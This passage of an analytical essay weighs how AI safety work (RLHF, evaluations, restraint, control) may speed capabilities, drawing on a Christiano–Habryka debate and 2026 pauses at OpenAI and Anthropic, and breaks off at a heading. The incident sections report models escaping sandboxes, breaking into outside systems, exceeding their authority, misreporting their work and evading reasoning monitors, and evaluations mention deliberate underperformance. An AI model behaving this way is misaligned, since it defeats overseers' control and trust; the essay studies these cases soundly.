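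The same numbers show how alignment research could undermine restraint. If it cut the risk from rushing to 30%, rushing alone would be worth 0.7. Mutual restraint would be worth at most 0.6, even if the research also eliminated the 10% risk. If both countries reasoned this way, they would rush, and the risk of extinction would rise from 10% to about 30%. This is an international form of the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe. The result depends on the invented values, and a country that cared little about dominating the world would still hold back.

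### Room for alignment research

Carlsmith sees the main purpose of a slowdown as giving alignment research more time. He therefore wants restraint to stop dangerous projects while allowing safety research and harmless uses of AI to continue, and to include a procedure for approving the next step once developers can show that it's safe. He compares this to a company policy that sets safety requirements at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause that ends when someone declares the problem solved.

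He especially wants to allow automated alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow. This requires fairly capable AI systems and a lot of computing power, as does automating capabilities research. The results may also leak. If a country asks an international body to approve its next model, the inspectors may need to see the model's algorithms to judge whether it is safe. If some of them secretly work for a rival, the rival's hidden project gets those algorithms.

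Within one country, a regulator could handle AI developers' secrets much as aviation authorities handle those of aircraft manufacturers. Internationally, Carlsmith sees no equally trusted third party. Countries could share everything, but the leading country would lose its advantage in algorithms. He thinks leaks from safety research are easier to manage than leaks from the approval process, because each developer could be required to prove its own system safe without publishing all its methods.

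### Why algorithms are harder to police than chips

Chips are easier to control than algorithms. A few companies make the most advanced chips, using rare and expensive equipment, and large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power, whereas a few people can share an idea for an algorithm in private. Researchers still need chips to test most ideas, which helps inspectors, but a government could run a secret project on chips that had escaped monitoring. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons, partly because the treaty had no effective means of verification.

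Better algorithms let a project reach the same performance with less computing power. If the requirement halves every *h* months, a hidden project with a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power catches up with a paused leader after

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{1}{f}$$

months. Carlsmith cites an estimate that *h* is about 8, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. A project with 10% of the computing power then catches up in about 27 months, and one with 1% in about 53. At the ends of the range, the project with 10% takes anywhere from 17 months to nearly four years.

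In this model, the pause shortens by eight months if one discovery that halves the computing power needed leaks from alignment research to the hidden project. The leak would shorten the pause by less if the hidden project would soon have made the discovery anyway. Progress would also probably slow during a pause because fewer people and chips would be working on it, although AI researchers could speed it up again.

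Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could police computing power well enough to prevent world-ending systems for at least a few years, tightening the limits as algorithms improve. He is much less confident that it could do so for decades. Being sure that nobody anywhere was working on forbidden algorithms might require frighteningly intrusive surveillance.

### The case for a complete halt

Some people conclude that even alignment research should stop. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares doubt that present-day humans are clever enough to align a superintelligence. They would use the time gained by stopping to enhance human intelligence, then leave the problem to the enhanced humans. Carlsmith observes that fear of capability breakthroughs is another reason for this position, since research that isn't done can't contribute to them. He adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability,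 so his opposition to alignment research may not be absolute.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a halt might look like. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was trained with about four times the upper limit. No one could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half its capacity, 16 chips would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify.

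Even this proposal wouldn't prevent all spillover. It would let people keep using existing models and train small ones without approval, and its ban on research is meant to be narrow. Someone studying why a permitted model deceives its users might still discover how to make it more capable. A stricter ban would prevent more spillover, but it would also block more of the research that could eventually make it safe to lift the ban.

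Carlsmith rejects a strategy that relies entirely on a halt. He doubts that governments could sustain one for decades, and expects most biological methods of enhancing intelligence to take more than one decade. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer might be quicker once the technology existed, but he thinks it is still far away. Developing it could also cause spillover, since learning how brains work might show people how to build AI. Alignment research during a halt is worth some risk of leaks if the halt is likely to end early, though that risk would be harder to justify if the halt could last as long as necessary.

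Waiting has risks too. *The Closing Window* (Scher et al., 2026), also from MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including through the spread of chips and the loss of bottlenecks in their supply. Algorithmic spillover would add to the problem by letting more groups build dangerous systems with the chips they already have.

### Spillover from restraint research

Restraint research can also help developers directly, most likely through capability evaluations. To find out what a model could do for an attacker, evaluators have to look for the best way to use it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. Project Naptime, a Google security project, then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure.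 The model then exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

Nobody had to train a new model to get this improvement, and others could learn from the method. However, Naptime's researchers wanted AI to find security flaws, which is commercially useful whether or not anyone is trying to restrain AI. So the example shows how much a model's performance can gain from better elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do), but little about how much of that better elicitation comes from safety researchers.

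Public benchmarks could also become targets. If safety researchers publish a difficult test of whether AI can do independent research, a company may train its models to pass it and then advertise the score. Barnett and Thiergart report that scores on many benchmarks rise steadily even when the underlying model stays the same. This shows that people get better at raising scores, but not that a safety benchmark led to work that would otherwise not have happened, and companies have plenty of other tests of coding and reasoning to aim for.

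Developers have less reason to train for high scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, since few customers want a chatbot that knows more about bioweapons. O'Brien's team did use WMDP-Bio as a training goal in one sense, because they trained their unfiltered model until it answered half the questions correctly. But the resulting models were weaker than existing open models, so they did not advance the state of the art. A high score also may not show much knowledge, as the longest-answer trick showed. The concern therefore applies mainly to benchmarks for abilities that companies already want, and researchers can reduce it by keeping some questions private.

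Evaluations can cause deployment spillover when developers treat a failure to find danger as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Better tools might reveal the ability later, or the model might be underperforming on purpose. A model that passes can therefore reach the market with dangerous abilities that nobody found. But evaluations can also provide evidence that persuades a company or government to stop, and without them a developer in a hurry might release the model anyway.

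Data filtering can similarly be used to strengthen a capability as well as limit it. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that needs little compute and recognises medical text so that it can be removed, but a company that wanted a better medical model could use the same classifier to find more medical text for training. They cite earlier work that improved particular abilities by carefully selecting training data. Developers already had that reason to study data selection, so restraint research probably adds only a little to what they would have learned anyway.

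Policy research on restraint produces no such tools, but it can give companies and governments a reason to race. A company needs a lead before it can give one up, so it may speed up now in the hope of slowing down later. Carlsmith also worries about discussions of AI safety that assume a lead in AI brings permanent military supremacy. Governments that believe this have a strong motive to gain that lead first.

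## How much RLHF added to capability, investment and speed

If RLHF hastened dangerous AI, it did so by making models more capable or easier to sell, which made later models arrive sooner. Researchers have tested its effect on capability directly. Its effect on investment depends largely on why one product, ChatGPT, succeeded. Estimates of its effect on speed are all guesses, though some people have explained theirs carefully.

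### What raters preferred and what models could do

The experiments behind most of this debate date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. They still matter as historical evidence because critics say RLHF did its harm in those years.

Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the much larger GPT-3, but this doesn't show that the smaller model contained more knowledge or was better at reasoning. Part of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how people prompted it. When Ouyang and colleagues compared models of equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

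Neither figure isolates the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference) against a 175-billion-parameter model with only the supervised training. That is a substantial gain, but supervised fine-tuning had already helped a lot. Versions of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against the same supervised model.

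RLHF also took little computing. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and the full InstructGPT training took 60, or about 1.6% of the GPT-3 figure. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This conclusion from OpenAI's own alignment team is a clear description of direct spillover.

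Some of the gains were in accuracy rather than style. When a task required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into InstructGPT's training did not fully eliminate the alignment tax. InstructGPT still scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation, though it scored higher on a test of common-sense sentence completion.

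Anthropic's early results were more favourable. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers picked the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so that the model could learn what to avoid. The researchers tested models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense.

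RLHF made the small models much worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when they had to answer without examples ("zero-shot") and did about as well as before when the prompt included some ("few-shot"). This suggests that RLHF, much like the examples, showed the models what the question called for. If it had taught them new facts or better reasoning, their few-shot results would probably have improved too. Bai and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models already trained on computer code got better at programming after RLHF on ordinary conversation. They presume that the models had become better at following instructions in general.

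RLHF's effect on capability reverses with model size, so results from small models can be misleading. Bai and colleagues point out that a researcher who had tested only small models would have concluded that RLHF always damages capability.

### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the cleanest historical test of whether RLHF made a model more capable. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from its original training on text.

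For comparison, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 70.0% for GPT-3.5 to 86.4% for the raw GPT-4. The two comparisons use different questions, but the 16-point gain from a better underlying model is far larger than the 0.3-point gain from RLHF.

Multiple-choice questions are a rather narrow test of what RLHF might do, because the model only has to pick a letter and an evaluator can show it the format first. RLHF should help more with tasks like writing a report or helping someone through a long problem, which depend more on understanding what the person wants. OpenAI also reported a large improvement after RLHF on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. But the model's calibration, which Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve, got worse.

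So in these early models, RLHF made existing abilities much easier to use and added little that a skilled prompter couldn't already get. That is still spillover if most users aren't skilled prompters, but it gives little reason to think RLHF improved the best the models could do.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

More recent studies look mainly at reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These studies usually say "safety tax" for the part of the alignment tax that comes from making a model refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as any drop in performance from before the safety training to after it, which can be written as

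$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here J is the model's performance on reasoning tasks, and θ₀ and θ are its parameters before and after safety training. If performance stays the same or improves, the tax is zero.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's capabilities. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, each for five passes over 1,000 examples of refusals. One version's examples contained a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other's came from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons at length before it refuses. They measured accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

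| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model almost harmless, but worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. A plausible explanation is that the refusals also taught it to stop thinking early. SafeChain lowered the model's average reasoning score by about 7 points and reduced harm half as much as the short refusals did. The size of that loss is a little uncertain, because one of the tests has only 30 problems and makes up a third of the average. SafeChain's developers had reported that it improved reasoning on some benchmarks.

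Results for other models varied. On a graduate-level science test, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers fell just from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's text came from a related model and resembled what the DeepSeek model would have written itself.

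Later methods build on that idea. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, then trains it on the reasoning it produces instead of text from a larger model. It reports favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning on two families of open models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another method that freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) starts earlier, adding synthetic text about AI to a model's original training data, and finds only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

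Reviews of this research disagree about whether the tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as unavoidable and notes that even the better remedies leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that the results depend on how researchers train and test the model, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that improving one must reduce the other. The position in *EvalSafetyGap* fits the evidence better, since the measured tax ranges from 1 to 31 points.

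Most of this work concerns refusals, and Huang's team used supervised fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about RLHF as a whole. It does suggest that direct spillover doesn't come from teaching a model to refuse. A method that lowers the tax might still cause deployment spillover, because the developer gives up less performance to get a model it is willing to release.

### What later reinforcement learning owes to RLHF

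The gains in reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used this method at large scale for R1. If RLHF made this kind of training possible, it may have added far more to capability than one would infer from GPT-4's exam scores.

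The evidence for such a link is indirect. Both methods have a language model write a complete response, score the response and adjust the model to score higher. InstructGPT used the PPO algorithm. DeepSeek used GRPO, a simpler variant that rewards an answer for scoring above the average of several answers to the same question.

RLHF's distinctive parts were the human comparisons and the reward model trained on them. In the reasoning training of DeepSeek's R1, a program that checks answers replaces both. PPO was a general reinforcement learning method that the RLHF researchers borrowed. DeepSeek also trained R1 to be helpful and harmless, but in a separate stage after the reasoning training.

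OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives 87.3% as the best earlier result on a set of school mathematics problems. The model that achieved it was trained by reinforcement learning against an "outcome reward model", a network that predicts whether an answer is correct. So by early 2023, researchers had combined a learned reward, as in RLHF, with problems that have definite answers, though this doesn't show that they needed RLHF to think of it.

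RLHF may have contributed more through software and experience. Christiano recalls that the team Irving started at OpenAI in 2018 had to build a lot of infrastructure to fine-tune language models with human feedback. Anyone who later wanted to use reinforcement learning on a large language model could draw on existing code and experienced people. How much time this saved is unknown. Reinforcement learning was already a major field, and its researchers had their own ambitions for language models, so RLHF more plausibly sped up the later work than made it possible.

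### Why ChatGPT succeeded

In February 2023, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch. They believed no consumer application had ever grown faster. The estimate relied on web traffic data, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice the December figure. When Habryka saw the UBS estimate, he raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

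He had begun by claiming that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that OpenAI's underlying models had improved a great deal in between. He gave more credit to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk to ordinary people, when earlier versions had been tools for developers, and to make it very easy to try. He added that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

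Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written examples and model outputs that reviewers had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and released it a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was better by a real but modest amount.

Other participants pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or made unrelated improvements. And text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison shows roughly what PPO and a reward model added to a simpler use of human feedback, not the total effect of human feedback.

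Users' impressions don't settle the question either. One commenter was unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in some small Turing tests, then found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out. Another noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer, but that might have been because it could take in more text at once, which has nothing to do with RLHF.

Several people thought the free chat window mattered most. One alignment researcher noted that developers already had access to versions of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and that these had caused far less excitement. This is good evidence that a better model wasn't enough without a better interface. It is weaker evidence that the interface would have been enough without RLHF, because millions of strangers use a free chatbot, and some will try to make it say something vile.

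Another commenter guessed that RLHF improves good responses only modestly but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies base release decisions largely on the bad ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) offers some support for the first part of this guess. It compared an RLHF model with one that had only supervised training. The RLHF model scored 44% on helpfulness and the supervised model scored 30%. On harmlessness, the scores were 62% and 5%.

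Habryka's main example of a product without RLHF is Microsoft's chatbot Sydney. One commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly. Sydney often repeated itself, which the commenter hadn't seen text-davinci-002 or Google's early chatbot LaMDA do, though neither used RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more disastrously than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training alone.

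Sydney suggests why modest differences on ordinary tests may be misleading. Hostile users look for a chatbot's worst responses, and they had been attacking ChatGPT for months with less dramatic results. Two models with similar average scores could therefore differ greatly in how much they embarrass the companies that release them.

On this evidence, RLHF probably didn't create most of the public's interest in ChatGPT. There is a stronger case that RLHF helped OpenAI keep a capable model open to anyone without a scandal. A company with good supervised data and filters might have done the same, perhaps later or with a more cautious product.

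### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. He put total investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies like Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought the total could easily vary by half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount.

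At first Christiano found this totally unreasonable. Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 had all influenced investment too, and he thought that estimates like Habryka's would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain. He later noticed that there was more room than this suggests. Independent effects combine through their squares, so 100 factors that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of

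$$\sqrt{100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

and not $1,000 billion. Once he understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, which is $10 billion as a share of $500 billion or $200 billion.

Another commenter thought the totals were inflated. If four large companies spent $50 billion each, each could pay about 55,000 people to work on AI and spend two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion in total. A smaller total wouldn't necessarily make ChatGPT less important, since $10 billion would then be a larger share. But Habryka based part of his case on the total, so his $10 billion figure might also be too high.

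Christiano guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year rise of that size would save 2% to 5% of 52 weeks, or about one to two and a half weeks. His estimate of less than a week implies that extra money buys less and less progress. If investment doubles every year, a lasting rise of 2% to 5% would put the industry 1.5 to 3.7 weeks ahead of schedule. Christiano's guess of one to two weeks is at the lower end of this range, which is reasonable if progress also depends on people and ideas that money can't quickly supply.

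He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, counting other effects as well as the extra investment.

Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending, and so would accelerate it three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and with this included he estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He was hugely uncertain about the multiplier, and the chance of a much fiercer race is even harder to estimate. One commenter thought that the involvement of large companies might instead slow AI down, because they can afford to comply with regulation that would burden smaller rivals.

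| What happened | Who is guessing | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment for one year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The same, with Habryka's multiplier | (arithmetic) | 3–10 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT, all effects | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| Release of ChatGPT, all effects | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

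Every number in the table is a guess, and the ChatGPT estimates cover ChatGPT's whole impact, of which RLHF accounts for only a share. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of that impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. If RLHF got a tenth of the credit, a figure invented here for illustration, its share of Christiano's estimate would be between one and three days.

Christiano's estimate of how much he accelerated AI covers both RLHF and his part in training early language models. Long after publishing his defence, he added the estimate to it, having seen how differently people had understood him. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, a 0.3% speedup comes to a little over four days, which matches his figure. He conceded that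 this is in some sense a big acceleration for one person.

Christiano and Habryka disagree less than the tone of their argument suggests. Christiano's highest estimate of ChatGPT's effect is half of Habryka's lowest, but neither thinks that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by years. Whether a few weeks matter is a separate question, and Habryka worried more about who had joined the race.

### Would others have built it?

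All these estimates depend on what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thought it would be better to estimate how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If GPT-4 would have got investors' attention anyway, ChatGPT brought their money forward by about three and a half months, a much smaller effect than permanently adding $10 billion.

The same reasoning applies to RLHF. As an invented example, suppose that RLHF arrived a year early and made AI progress 2% faster during that year. The gain would be about one week of progress. If it arrived only three months early, the gain would be under two days.

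Christiano argued that his group built RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have built it once it did. John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He expected that they would have developed RLHF or something equally good. He thought that in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder methods work just as well.

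Habryka didn't think Schulman was a fair example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. He wanted examples of RLHF teams independent of Christiano's circle. He pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF system in the two and a half years or so between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of the same people worked there. DeepMind's Sparrow is also weak evidence for Christiano's position, because Irving had come from OpenAI.

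Conjecture's more general answer is that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people are competing to find them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and they faced little commercial pressure. So an idea that seems obvious to an alignment researcher might have gone unused for years. Conjecture allows that RLHF was perhaps easy enough that someone would have found it eventually, but warns against assuming the same of other ideas.

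The published record partly supports both sides. Ouyang and colleagues cite work from 2018 to 2020 that used human feedback as a reward in dialogue, translation and story writing. Around the same time, other groups were training models to follow instructions without reinforcement learning. So the basic ideas were not confined to OpenAI's safety researchers, but it took a well-funded team several years to make them work on a large language model. Soon after InstructGPT appeared, the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* said that people interested purely in capabilities should pay attention too, which suggests some of them hadn't been.

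How much RLHF added depends on the next best method as well as the date. Christiano says that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. But *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that learning from ranked preferences performs much better than imitation, and often improves more as models get larger. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its supervised version also suggests that RLHF has a clear advantage. Still, a clear advantage in an experiment may add little to sales if customers care mostly about the underlying model.

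It seems likely, then, that without the safety researchers RLHF would still have arrived, but later, and that companies would have sold somewhat worse chatbots in the meantime. Nobody has good evidence on how long the delay would have been. In reply to Conjecture, Rohin Shah suggested estimating how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. That is the right quantity to estimate, but it requires a judgement about research that never happened.

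The replaceability argument also reduces the benefits that can be credited to RLHF work. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have built RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that scientists mainly have an effect by doing things sooner and in a different way. But if RLHF came only slightly early, alignment researchers gained little extra time to build on it.

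Christiano thinks the best argument against his work having had much impact is that his group couldn't make good use of the time gained by building RLHF early. He had expected methods like debate to start giving interesting results with Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF had to wait for larger models. He accepts that others would have built RLHF by then anyway, and that his group could have spent the intervening years on approaches that work better at small scale.

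## What held back and released AI systems in 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed systems for stated safety reasons, then started most of them again. These cases allow a more direct test of deployment spillover than the history of RLHF does, because nobody can rerun the years before ChatGPT without RLHF. If a safety failure stops a system, research that fixes the failure should speed the system's return.

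A pause is good evidence of this only if the company would otherwise have carried on, if the restart depended on the fix, and if safety research sped up the fix. Companies have published a fair amount about the first two conditions and almost nothing about the third.

### Training and internal use

One of the models OpenAI withdrew could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some of its staff access, the model did things that the company hadn't predicted from its tests. For example, it published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only inside the company.

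Before giving staff access to the model again, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It also added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can halt the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access several weeks before 20 July but hasn't said how long the withdrawal lasted.

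The model published a better way to train small language models. Six later records in a public contest built on it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In this case, better containment would have slowed a tiny capability advance.

The next stoppage was much larger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the stoppage to the break-in and to early signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

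During the pause, OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. The requirements included stronger alignment training, but most of the changes OpenAI describes are control measures.

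OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. The case for low spillover from control depended on few customers being willing to pay for such a safeguard. OpenAI paid for this one itself because valuable work would otherwise have stayed stopped.

OpenAI restarted each project once it met the new standard, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Many other projects were still waiting on 18 August. Restarting in this order gives safety research a small head start, so the same safeguards can do less to speed up capabilities than if every project resumed at once.

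On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in an environment that a partner had misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company then paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks, with scoring rules, on which a model trains) for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier to detect attempts to leave the test environment. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments stayed off pending human review, and others needed a newer version of the classifier.

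Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that the pauses were to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run. This comes close to describing deployment spillover from control. If the monitor had already existed, training could presumably have resumed sooner or never stopped.

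OpenAI paused work again in September, suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This followed an incident on the 20th, when a research model that it was training without internet access reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped.

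The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. So capable AI systems helped with the control work that allowed OpenAI to train more capable systems.

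### Public release

Hacking ability was also the main obstacle to releasing Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help.

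OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity functions. OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release under its own policy.

Most of this is restraint, specifically what Siddiqui and colleagues call capability control. OpenAI left the ability in the model and limited who could use it. The company could then sell all the model's other functions. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Gizmodo reports that the company said in April it wouldn't release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. By August it was selling Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that block prohibited hacking, while selected partners could use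 Claude Mythos 5 without those safeguards.

Goal alignment also affected Astra's release. OpenAI wanted evidence that the model would stay within its authority even when no malicious user was involved. It then used that evidence to advertise the product, which makes this commercial as well as deployment spillover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* tells customers they can delegate tasks with greater confidence, and cites a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in its own simulations, as Mint notes, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, so OpenAI's customers may have been too easily reassured.

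The clearest case for goal alignment is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and that it also tended to exceed its authority without checking with the user. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off.

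Monitoring could have blocked some of the unauthorised actions. It would have helped less with the inaccurate reports, since a customer who delegates a week's work needs a true account of it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning for use in later versions.

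OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation. The cancelled model was due in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade. The delay hurt OpenAI in a competitive market. Anthropic launched a new model on the day the cancellation became public, and GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

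Better alignment may have ended this delay, but the published evidence is mixed. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The results don't include GPT-6.1, the model OpenAI cancelled, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a large improvement on it. But concerns about honest reporting were one reason for the cancellation, and GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra on part of that.

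### What each kind of research would have fixed

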